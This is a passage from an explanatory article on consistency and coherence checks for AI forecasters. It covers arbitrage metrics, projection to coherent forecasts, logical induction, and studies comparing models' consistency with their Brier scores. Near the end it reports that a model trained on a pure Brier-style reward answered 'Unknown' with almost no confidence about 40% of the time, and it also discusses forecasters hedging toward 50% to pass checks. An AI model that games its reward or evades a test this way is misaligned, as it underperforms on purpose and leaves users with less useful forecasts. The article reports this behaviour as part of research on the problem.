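| 50% and 60% | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.14 |
| 60% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.041 | 0.29 |
| 89% and 1% | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.30 |
| Failure threshold | None | 0.01 | 0.129 |

Under the linear program, 60% and 60% is the worst pair, while under the other two measures, 89% and 1% is slightly worse. The arbitrage metric also gives very small violations for small gaps near 50%. Shrinking the gap from 10 points to 1 reduces the violation by a factor of about 100.

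The choice of 400 simulations sets how strict the metric is and isn't based on measurements of any model's randomness. The metric also assumes that the forecaster runs new simulations for every question. A forecaster who used the same 400 simulations for every question would never be incoherent, because the shares with and without rain always add up to 100%.

### Ten checks

Paleka and colleagues apply both of their metrics to ten rules, each involving between two and four forecasts.

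| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negation | F(A) + F(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | F(A) = F(B), if A and B mean the same |
| Consequence | F(A) ≤ F(B), if A implies B |
| And | F(A) + F(B) − 1 ≤ F(A and B) ≤ the smaller of F(A) and F(B) |
| Or | The larger of F(A) and F(B) ≤ F(A or B) ≤ F(A) + F(B) |
| And–or | F(A) + F(B) = F(A and B) + F(A or B) |
| But | F(A or B) = F(A) + F(B but not A) |
| Conditional | F(A and B) = F(A) · F(B given A) |
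| Double conditional | F(A, B and C) = F(A) · F(B given A) · F(C given A and B) |
| Expected evidence | F(A) = F(A given B) · F(B) + F(A given not B) · (1 − F(B)) |

For example, if A has an 80% chance and B has a 70% chance, the chance of both must be between 50% and 70%. The rules overlap because any forecasts that satisfy the "and" and "and–or" rules also satisfy the "or" rule. For the three inequalities, a forecast inside the allowed range passes. If it falls outside, the frequentist metric treats the broken inequality as an equation and measures how far apart its two sides are.

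Combining two random questions can produce a strange one, such as what SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice harvest grows by 40%. A model might do badly on such a question just because it is unusual. Paleka and colleagues therefore had a language model rate how relevant the questions in each of 2,000 possible combinations were to one another, and kept the 200 highest-rated combinations for each check.

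### Moving to the nearest coherent forecast

Incoherent forecasts are also less accurate than they could be. For any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower total squared error in every possible outcome. De Finetti began the study of this connection, and Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved it for a wide class of error measures. With squared error, the coherent forecast closest to the original is always more accurate, and replacing the original with it is called projection.

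The proof represents a forecast for n events as a point with n coordinates. Each possible outcome is also a point, with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every event that doesn't. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these outcome points, so they form a shape with no dents or holes. For an event and its negation, the shape is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

Let q be an incoherent forecast, c the nearest coherent one, and w any outcome. The straight line from c to w lies entirely inside the shape. If the first step along it came closer to q, then c wouldn't be the nearest point. The angle at c between the directions to q and w must therefore be at least 90 degrees. By the law of cosines,

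|q − w|² ≥ |q − c|² + |c − w|².

The left side is the total squared error of the original forecast, and the last term is the total squared error of the projected one. Projection therefore reduces the error by at least |q − c|², whichever outcome occurs.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to both A and not A. The nearest coherent forecast is 0.5 for each. If A is true, the total squared error falls from 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, but the error on A rises from 0.16 to 0.25. The guarantee applies only to the total, so someone who only wanted to know about A may get a worse answer.

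Projection also gives a single correction for the earlier football example, in which a model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting past the group stage. The nearest coherent forecast is 45% for both.

| What happens | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina wins the cup | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| Argentina gets past the group stage but doesn't win | 0.610 | 0.505 |
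| Argentina goes out in the group stage | 0.410 | 0.405 |

In two of the three outcomes, the improvement is only 0.005. The guaranteed gain is the square of the distance moved, so it is tiny when the violation is small. A forecaster who knows that one of the two estimates is more reliable might do better on average by changing only the other, but would no longer be guaranteed to improve in every outcome. ArbitrageForecaster, a program Paleka and colleagues built to correct forecasts, makes a similar adjustment based on logarithmic profits instead of squared error.

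The theorem holds for any continuous error measure that encourages honesty, though the meaning of "nearest" depends on the measure. Under squared error, a forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance expects an error of 0.24 if they say 60% and 0.2425 if they say 65%. Absolute error encourages exaggeration, because saying 65% instead of 60% lowers the expected error from 0.48 to 0.47. Predd and colleagues also prove a converse, that no other forecast can match or beat a coherent one in every outcome.

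A coherent forecast can still be bad. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. These forecasts are perfectly coherent, since they fit a distribution that gives that outcome a probability of 100%. No Dutch book exists against them, and projection leaves them unchanged.

Such a forecaster is badly calibrated. Calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and testing it usually requires knowing the outcomes. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) notes that coherence checks can reveal some calibration errors without the outcomes. Suppose a model separately judges four answers to each question, exactly one of which is right, and its four probabilities add up to 120% on average. It gives the answers an average probability of 30%, but only 25% of them are right, so a tester can tell that the model is overconfident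 without knowing which answers are right.

### Small checks and large contradictions

Each of the ten checks covers a few forecasts, but contradictions can involve many more. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that stocks A and B will move in opposite directions tomorrow, and the same chance for B and C and for A and C. Any two of these forecasts are compatible, but all three together are not. Each stock goes either up or down, so at least two of the three must move together, and no more than two of the statements can be true. Their probabilities therefore can't add up to more than 200%, but here they add up to 240%. If a ticket pays $1 when its statement is true, a trader who sells a third of a ticket on each statement at the model's probabilities collects 80 cents and pays out at most 67.

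Contradictions can also be spread over far more statements, as He and colleagues proved with a construction that works like an exam timetable. Suppose a school has ten exams and nine time slots, and for each of the 45 pairs of exams, a model gives a 100% probability that the two will be at different times. The 45 statements can't all be true, because at least two exams must share a slot. But any 44 of them can be, so a tester who checks every group of up to 44 statements will find nothing wrong. Lowering each probability from 100% to about 98% would make the full set coherent, so the linear program gives the set a score of only 0.022.

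Dragonevskiy describes a series of increasingly demanding tests, in which traders at level k may combine bets on at most k statements. Two statements are enough to exploit inconsistent probabilities for a statement and its negation, and three are enough for a conjunction and its two parts. A model's score never falls as k increases. When traders can bet on all the statements at once, the score equals the one from the full linear program.

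The lower rungs are practical to check because they involve only small groups of statements. One hundred statements form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and each triple has at most eight possible outcomes. The full test considers all 100 statements together, so it may have to cover up to 2¹⁰⁰ outcomes, or about 10³⁰. Andrews and Sarkar could run the full test because they used few outcomes. With returns divided into four ranges, a forecast for one stock has 4 possible outcomes over one day and 256 over four days, but would have about 10¹⁸ over 30 days.

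Deciding whether a list of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to verify. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) traces the problem to the 19th-century logician George Boole and credits the proof to Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou in 1988. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) explains why the result holds. Coherence is easy to verify given a distribution that fits the probabilities, and for 100 statements, a distribution over 101 outcomes is always enough. Finding one is hard in general because, when every stated probability is 100%, the problem becomes satisfiability, a classic NP-complete problem that asks whether all the statements can be true together.

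Local checks are sometimes enough to show that all the forecasts fit together. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (2020) surveys fields, including databases and quantum mechanics, where pieces of information can agree wherever they overlap but not fit together as a whole. In some of these settings, researchers have proved that pieces that agree locally always fit together if the overlaps form no cycles. Likewise, if each question in a question tree appears only once and nothing else links the branches, forecasts that are coherent at every split can be joined into a single distribution. In practice, two branches often share a question, such as whether interest rates will rise, and this creates a cycle.

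Projection also works with partial checks. Dragonevskiy points out that the forecasts that pass every test on a given rung form another solid shape containing every possible outcome, so the same proof applies. Moving to the nearest point of that shape lowers the total squared error whatever the outcome, even if the forecasts still contain larger contradictions.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

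De Finetti's standard is impossible to meet for mathematical questions. The question of whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 has only one possible answer, so a coherent forecaster must give it a probability of either 0% or 100%. Anyone who hasn't worked out the digit might sensibly say 10%. But if it is a 7, someone who has computed it can buy a ticket from that forecaster for 10 cents that is certain to pay $1. To be safe from every Dutch book, a forecaster would have to know every logical consequence of what they already know.

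Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, propose a weaker standard for forecasters with limited time to think. In their model, a market sets a new price for every mathematical statement each day, while a theorem prover slowly works out which statements are true. Traders may use only strategies whose running time grows no faster than some power of the number of days so far. The market is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it, meaning that no trader's possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. This definition limits how much computation a trader can do, rather than how many statements a bet can involve, as Dragonevskiy's ladder does.

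The main theorem is that a computer program can meet this standard. For any given trader, the program can find prices at which that trader has nothing to gain by trading. It combines a growing list of traders into one, then sets each day's prices so that the combined trader has nothing worth buying or selling.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of each statement converges, and that the limiting prices are fully coherent. The prices also come to satisfy many logical relationships before the answers can be computed. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. For each input, the prices of the three statements about its output should add up to $1. If the total repeatedly rose more than a cent above $1, a trader could sell one ticket of each kind every time, wait for the theorem prover to settle the question, and keep at least a cent. The trader's winnings would grow without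 limit, which the definition rules out. The total must therefore approach $1, even while nobody knows which output is correct.

Similarly, if an efficient procedure generates a series of true statements, the market learns to price each new one near $1, possibly long before the theorem prover confirms it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account by the same researchers, compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough earlier ones. The limiting prices are also not dogmatic, meaning that a statement's price can approach $1 only if the statement is provable, and $0 only if it can be disproved.

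All of these results concern the market's eventual behavior. They give no useful bound on how long the market takes to reach it, so prices on any particular day may be badly incoherent. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

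## Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

Forecasting is the main test of consistency checks outside games. Nobody knows the right answer when a model makes a forecast, but it usually becomes known later. Researchers can measure the model's consistency violations immediately, calculate its Brier score once the outcomes are known, and check whether the two are correlated.

Researchers could instead backtest, which means asking about events that have already happened. Paleka and colleagues describe two problems with this. First, the model's training data may include the outcome, and testers often don't know what that data contained. Second, some kinds of question have no useful history. In 2019, for example, someone testing how well a model forecasts pandemics would have had few past pandemics to ask about.

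### AI forecasters in late 2026

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus is a forecasting website, and the Cup is a contest lasting about four months, open to people and machines. AI systems also came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. But the people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the best human forecasters.

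Metaculus makes a stricter comparison in its FutureEval tournaments, where a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answer the same questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus chooses the bots by their results on other questions, so a bot can't join the team through luck on the questions used to compare the teams.

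Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the team of professionals beat the team of the best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than 90% of the time. The professionals had won by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points, and individual professionals took the top four places.

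Another benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison depends on extrapolation. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where forecasters can see the current price. According to *The Copier Line*, 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, says in *Not So Fast* that language models have not matched superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small.

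Most of this evidence concerns events a few months away. Good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested them rigorously over several years, so nobody knows how they compare with people at forecasting that far ahead. A user who wants a forecast for 2035 can still check whether it is consistent with the model's other forecasts, even without an outcome or a long track record to judge it by.

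### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

The first large test of this kind came when AI forecasters were still much worse than people. Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, with 1,220 variants. They scored consistency violations from 0 to 1 and counted any score above 0.2 as a strong violation.

| Check | Size of a violation | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
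|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Distance of the two probabilities' total from 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Largest gap between any two wordings | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | How far the forecasts for five dates depart from the right order | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | Square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of A given B times the probability of B equals the probability of B given A times the probability of A. Both products are the chance that A and B both happen. GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5-turbo on the first three checks but only slightly better on the Bayes' rule check. Fluri and his co-authors suggested that complicated checks might therefore keep exposing errors as models improve.

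The four checks are not equally strict, though. Because the measure for Bayes' rule takes a square root, a gap of 0.04 between the two products counts as a strong violation. Suppose a model gives A a 50% chance, B a 40% chance, and A given B a 60% chance. The probability of B given A should then be 48%. If the model gives 60% instead, the products are 0.24 and 0.30, a strong violation. A 12-point error on a negation would not count as strong. So GPT-4's 58.8% and 10.9% don't show that it was five times worse at conditional probability than at negation.

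The researchers asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo exactly the same question four times and found that random variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations they had seen with paraphrases.

The negation check used only questions that would resolve in 2025 or later, in case the models had already seen the answers to earlier ones. The study could therefore show that many forecasts were unreliable, but not whether more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

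### Testing consistency against outcomes

To find out, Paleka and colleagues built two sets of questions that had resolved after the models' training data ended. The first came from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site. They collected more than 500 questions that had resolved between May and mid-August 2024 and kept the 242 that passed a quality check.

For the second set, a language model wrote questions based on news articles. Articles usually report things that happened, so most questions drawn from them would be answered yes. To balance the set, the researchers had a model change key details, such as who was involved, while keeping the theme. An AI search service then looked up the answers, and its error rate was below 5% in the researchers' tests. This produced 2,621 questions about events in July and August 2024, and the study used 1,000 of them.

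GPT-4o then turned these questions into groups that should satisfy the ten rules described earlier, such as a question and its negation. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, with and without instructions to reason step by step. Most forecasters answered 5,000 groups of questions, 500 for each rule, but o1-preview answered only 50 per rule because it was expensive to run.

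The table shows how closely forecasters' average violations tracked their Brier scores. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Lower is better for both measures, so a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The arbitrage metric measures violations by a trader's guaranteed profit, and the frequentist metric compares them with the random error of a reasonable forecaster.

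| Check | Arbitrage, website questions | Arbitrage, news questions | Frequentist, website questions | Frequentist, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
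| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| And–or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The conditional check, which tests whether probabilities multiply correctly, predicted accuracy well in every column. The negation check was much less dependable. On the website questions, forecasters with smaller negation violations were usually more accurate, but on the news questions they were slightly less accurate.

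Hedging may explain part of this pattern. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks, including negation, and fails only the "but", conditional and double conditional checks. In the conditional check, for example, the probability of both events should be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but this forecaster still answers 50%. On the news questions, the three checks this forecaster fails have the highest correlations under the arbitrage metric. A check that someone can pass by staying close to 50% is unlikely to separate well-informed forecasters from vague ones.

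### How strong is the evidence?

Paleka and his co-authors warn that they tested only a small selection of forecasters, which may not represent later ones. Even if consistency had nothing to do with accuracy, a sample of 12 forecasters would show a correlation above 0.58 or below −0.58 about one time in 20. The table has 40 correlations for individual checks, so a few could be high by chance. The correlation for the conditional check is more convincing because it is high on both sets of questions.

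The researchers also excluded forecasters with a Brier score above 0.25, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Including them could have inflated the correlation, since a very weak model is likely to be both inconsistent and inaccurate.

The same problem exists in a milder form among the remaining models, because more capable models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent. To see how much general ability could explain, the researchers correlated Brier scores with error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The correlation was 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. Correlations with Brier scores were only a little higher for the combined arbitrage metric, at 0.62 and 0.49, but higher still for the combined frequentist metric, at 0.85 and 0.66.

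With so few forecasters, the difference between 0.62 and 0.55 could easily be chance. The arbitrage results therefore don't show that consistency reveals much about accuracy beyond what an ordinary exam would. But unlike an exam, consistency checks don't need an answer key, and they can use the kind of question the user wants to ask, such as one about elections in Brazil or the price of oil.

Differences in how recent the models' training data were may have weakened the correlations. A capable model with older data can get a worse Brier score than a weaker model trained on later news, even though older data don't prevent it from giving consistent probabilities.

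Even capable models were often inconsistent. Under the arbitrage metric, o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of negation checks on the website questions and 52% on the news questions.

### A benchmark that resolves in 2028

All of those events took place within a few months. For longer forecasts, Paleka and colleagues based their 3,000 published checks on 900 questions that resolve by or in 2028. A language model wrote the questions, using six examples to guide the style and tags, such as Brazil or the NBA, to vary the subject. The researchers removed duplicates and had GPT-4o write detailed rules for deciding each answer.

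The benchmark can't yet show whether consistency predicts accuracy several years ahead. The researchers hypothesize that the relationship may extend to longer horizons. If they keep the forecasts, they can test this after 2028 by comparing each model's Brier score with the consistency violations they measured earlier.

The relationship may well be weaker at long range. Knowing the latest news and how often similar events happen can help a forecaster a lot over three months, but over four years more depends on events that no forecaster could have foreseen. Consistent forecasters might still do better on average, but luck would account for more of the difference between any two Brier scores, so detecting the advantage would take more questions.

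### A hundredfold difference in coherence

Andrews and Sarkar ran a larger and more recent test on 15 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used questions about stock returns because the logical relations between them are exact, so no language model has to judge whether two questions are opposites.

The researchers chose 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date. For each stock, the model saw the previous 60 daily returns but not the company's name. The researchers divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and the certain one. They asked the model for the probability of each event in a separate session, then calculated the trader's largest guaranteed profit.

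The study collected 365,100 forecasts, but most came from experiments on one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The other 14 models each made 1,400 forecasts.

| | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed profit per $1 staked | $0.002 | $0.199 |
| Brier score | 0.1966 | 0.2157 |

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model and Mistral Small 3.2 the least, and the guaranteed profit was almost a hundred times as large for Mistral. The models' Brier scores differed much less, but the rankings by coherence and by Brier score largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 means identical rankings).

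Brier scores had little room to differ, because daily stock returns are very hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve with a mean of zero and the same spread as in the previous 60 days, a forecaster who knew only this curve would expect a score of about 0.205 on these 14 events. Most of each model's score therefore reflects uncertainty that it could not have removed, which makes accuracy hard to compare. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence, but only 32 differed clearly in accuracy.

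Part of the relationship between coherence and accuracy is mathematical. Predd and colleagues proved that replacing incoherent forecasts with the nearest coherent ones always lowers their total squared error. For Mistral Small 3.2, whatever the stocks did, this would lower the Brier score by at least 0.003, which is about 15% of the gap between the best and worst models' scores.

Some models finished training after the sample period, so their training data may include the returns. A model that had memorised every outcome would have a perfect Brier score and perfectly coherent forecasts, which would strengthen the correlation for the wrong reason. Since every Brier score was close to 0.2, no model can have memorised many of the outcomes.

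### The same model can be coherent or incoherent

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to study what makes forecasts less coherent. Adding questions about what two stocks would do on the same day increased the guaranteed profit by $0.0024 per $1, more than the whole profit in the basic test. More questions give the trader more bets, so they also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the events were related. Forecasts for the more closely related sets were less coherent, increasing the guaranteed profit by $0.001 for two stocks and $0.002 for two days.

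Irrelevant remarks had an even larger effect. The researchers added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the seven notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent, some by about a factor of ten. The most harmful were a remark about feeling optimistic and one from someone who knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Even a note that the person's phone battery was at 70% made the forecasts somewhat less coherent. A model that shifts every answer towards 70% will contradict itself, because the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%.

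Useful information didn't always improve coherence either. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its forecasts more coherent, but telling it to count the past returns in each range and use the proportions as a starting point made them less coherent. Forecasts also became less coherent when the model saw the company's name, and even less coherent when it also saw a news headline.

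When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in a single query, the incoherence almost disappeared, and rounding could account for what remained. 95% of the model's answers were identical across five runs, so randomness wasn't the main reason for its incoherence in separate sessions.

The researchers also asked about the return on a single trading day 2, 5 or 10 years later. The guaranteed profit was between $0.007 and $0.008 at each horizon, about four times the profit for the next day. Nobody can measure the accuracy of the 10-year forecasts until 2035.

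### Ranking forecasters and trusting forecasts

The correlations in these studies are more useful for ranking models than for judging individual forecasts. Suppose someone must choose between two models with no track record. If violations and Brier scores both follow bell curves, then at a correlation of 0.62 the model with fewer violations will be more accurate about 71% of the time. This falls to 66% at a correlation of 0.49 and rises to 87% at 0.92. By the same calculation, the model with the better MMLU score would be more accurate 69% of the time on the website questions and 62% on the news questions.

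These figures are for two models picked at random from a group with a wide range of ability. Choosing between two leading models is harder, because both are likely to be good and small differences in consistency may not mean much. The ranking may also change with the subject, as it did when the correlation for negation went from positive to negative between two sets of questions from the same summer. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that they haven't shown whether their ranking would hold if they asked the questions differently, and GPT-OSS-120B's results show that such changes can matter a great deal.

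Both studies compare averages across forecasters. They don't show that the forecasts from one model that agree best with its other answers are also its most accurate. Using consistency to judge a single forecast would require that evidence.

Less consistent forecasts could be more accurate. Suppose a model has learned that governments fall in about 10% of years, and gives that probability for any country it has little information about. It will give 10% however the question is worded, and 90% for the negation, so it will pass both the paraphrase and negation checks. For a country in a political crisis, the same model may use news reports and give 60% in one session and 70% in another. These forecasts are less consistent, but they may well be closer to the truth than 10%.

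Researchers could test this by comparing the Brier scores of one model's resolved forecasts with large consistency violations against those with small ones. A strong relationship between violation size and accuracy would give users a reason to trust some of the model's answers more than others.

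## Does making a model's probabilities consistent make them more accurate?

Studies that compare different forecasters can't show that consistency improves accuracy, since more capable models tend to do better on both. A more direct test is to make one forecaster's probabilities more consistent and see whether its Brier score improves. Researchers have tried this with prompts, corrections to finished forecasts, and further training.

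### Prompting

Fluri and colleagues tried the mildest intervention, changing only the prompt, on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Their negation prompt told the model to write out the opposite question first and then answer both together. A user who asked about an event in one session and its opposite in another would then get answers based on the same pair of questions. Their paraphrase prompt told the model to rewrite the question in a standard form and answer that instead, in the hope that every wording would lead to the same form.

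The table shows how often each model committed strong violations.

| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original prompt | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, negation prompt | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, paraphrase prompt | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original prompt | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, negation prompt | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
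| GPT-3.5-turbo, paraphrase prompt | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |

The negation prompt reduced GPT-4's strong negation violations from 19 to 5 of 175 pairs. With the same prompt, GPT-4's paraphrase violations rose from 13 to 18 of 104 questions and its Bayes' rule violations from 30 to 35 of 51, but chance could explain increases that small. The paraphrase prompt didn't reduce paraphrase violations, partly because the models did not always convert the paraphrases to the same standard wording.

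Fluri and his co-authors wanted to know whether improving one kind of consistency would improve the others, because developers can train a model on only a limited number of checks. These results gave them little reason to think it would. The researchers did not measure whether the prompts made the forecasts more accurate.

### Correcting finished forecasts

ArbitrageForecaster, the program that Paleka and colleagues built, leaves the model alone and changes its answers. To forecast an event A using the negation check, it works as follows:

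1. Write the related question, "not A".
2. Ask the model for both probabilities separately.
3. Find the consistent pair of probabilities that would earn a trader the largest guaranteed profit against the model's originals.
4. Return the new probability for A and discard the one for "not A".

For a negation, the third step amounts to averaging the model's forecast for A with 100% minus its forecast for "not A". The program averages the two as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which gives more weight to probabilities near 0% or 100%. If the model gives A a probability of 50% and "not A" 60%, the program averages 50% and 40% and returns about 45%. For a paraphrase, both forecasts already refer to the same event, so the program averages them the same way without subtracting either from 100%.

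ArbitrageForecaster's corrected forecasts can still be inconsistent, because it writes new related questions for each question it receives. Suppose a model gives a question 50%, a paraphrase of it 60%, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 70%. Given the original question, ArbitrageForecaster compares it with the first paraphrase and returns about 55%. Given the first paraphrase, it compares that with the second and returns about 65%, so the two corrected answers are still 10 points apart.

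One remedy is to run the program on its own output. In the example, a second round would average the 55% and the 65% and return about 60% for the original question. Paleka and his co-authors prove that if the forecasts converge over many rounds to values strictly between 0 and 1, the violations shrink to zero. The proof assumes that the program always generates the same related questions from a given question, which is realistic only for negations and paraphrases.

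Using all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and each further round multiplies the number of calls by 49. With GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, Paleka and colleagues estimated a cost of about 2 cents per question for one round and $2,500 for four. They therefore tested only the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks, repeating the expected evidence check with a new event B each time.

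The table gives average violations under the arbitrage metric, and Brier scores, for questions based on news articles.

| Correction to GPT-4o-mini | Negation | Paraphrase | Conditional | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation, four rounds | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase, four rounds | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
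| Negation and paraphrase, four rounds | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence, four times | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each correction reduced the violations it targeted. But the negation correction more than doubled violations of the conditional check, and it made the forecasts less accurate. The paraphrase and expected evidence corrections made the forecasts slightly more accurate. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the program did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks.

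The damage from the negation correction looks partly like hedging toward 50%. Violations rose with every round on the three checks that constant answers of 50% fail ("but", conditional and double conditional), while violations of the paraphrase and consequence checks fell. Hedging can't explain all the damage, though, because violations also rose on the "and" and "and–or" checks, which constant answers of 50% pass.

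The expected evidence correction was the most promising, since it reduced the average violation on all ten checks. Paleka and his co-authors had hoped for this, because the check makes the forecast for A take account of B, as the forecast for the rocket launch took account of the licence. The experiment doesn't show whether the probability rule itself helped, so they suggest comparing the correction with simply telling a model to think about the related questions before it answers.

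### Why a correction can hurt the forecast that matters

These results are consistent with the theorem that projection always lowers total squared error. The theorem applies to the sum over a whole set of questions, so the error can still rise on a single question, which may be the only one a user cares about.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A forecaster says a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. This is impossible, because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. Projection sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and projection makes it worse. The total squared distance from the true probabilities still falls from 0.04 to 0.025, because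 the second forecast's squared error falls by more than the first's rises, but someone who asked only about the 1% margin gets a less accurate answer.

ArbitrageForecaster has a similar guarantee. The trader's profit equals the improvement in the forecasts' total logarithmic score, so the set as a whole always gets better. But the program returns only one forecast from the set, and the Brier scores in the table measure only that forecast. The negation correction moves it towards the probability implied by the model's answer to the opposite question, which may be less accurate than the original forecast.

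GPT-4o-mini's Brier score rose from 0.185 to 0.204 after one round of the negation correction, possibly because its forecasts for the opposite questions were less accurate than those for the original questions. When forecasts for a question and its opposite add up to 100%, they have the same squared error, so the pair's errors would total 2 × 0.204 = 0.408 after the correction. If the correction were an exact projection, it couldn't have increased this total, so the forecasts for the opposite questions would have had a Brier score of at least 0.408 − 0.185 = 0.223 beforehand. ArbitrageForecaster averages log-odds, so this bound is only approximate. Yuan and colleagues measured a gap in the same direction for a forecaster based on GPT-5.1, which had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their opposites.

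The theorem also doesn't cover yes-or-no accuracy, which counts a probability above 50% as a yes. Dragonevskiy projected the answers of a small language model on 206 pairs of factual claims. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs made up of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs that worded the same claim in two ways.

Projection can lower accuracy while improving squared error. If a model gives a true claim 55% in one wording and 35% in another, one of its two answers is right. Projection changes both to 45%, which makes both answers wrong but reduces the total squared error from 0.625 to 0.605. When two answers conflict, projection keeps the more confident one (here the 35%, which is further from 50%) and reverses the other. It therefore raises accuracy only if the more confident answer is right in more than half of these conflicts. In Dragonevskiy's experiment,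 this must have been true for negations but not for paraphrases.

### Training on outcomes alone

Projection uses only the forecast probabilities, so it can't determine which of two conflicting forecasts is better. Training on resolved questions provides information about which of a model's forecasts are reliable. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained a forecaster this way and then measured its consistency, which the training had not rewarded.

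They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into some 52,000 questions, such as which country would host the COP30 climate summit. Their model, OpenForecaster-8B, has 8 billion parameters. It gives its best answer and the probability q that this answer is right. The reward is

1 + 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

Without the first 1, this is a version of the Brier score. When the researchers used only that version, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a correct answer given with low confidence earned very little, such as 0.19 at 10% confidence. Adding the 1 for correct answers raised this to 1.19, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The researchers also trained the model on about 2,000 yes-or-no questions, using the ordinary Brier score.

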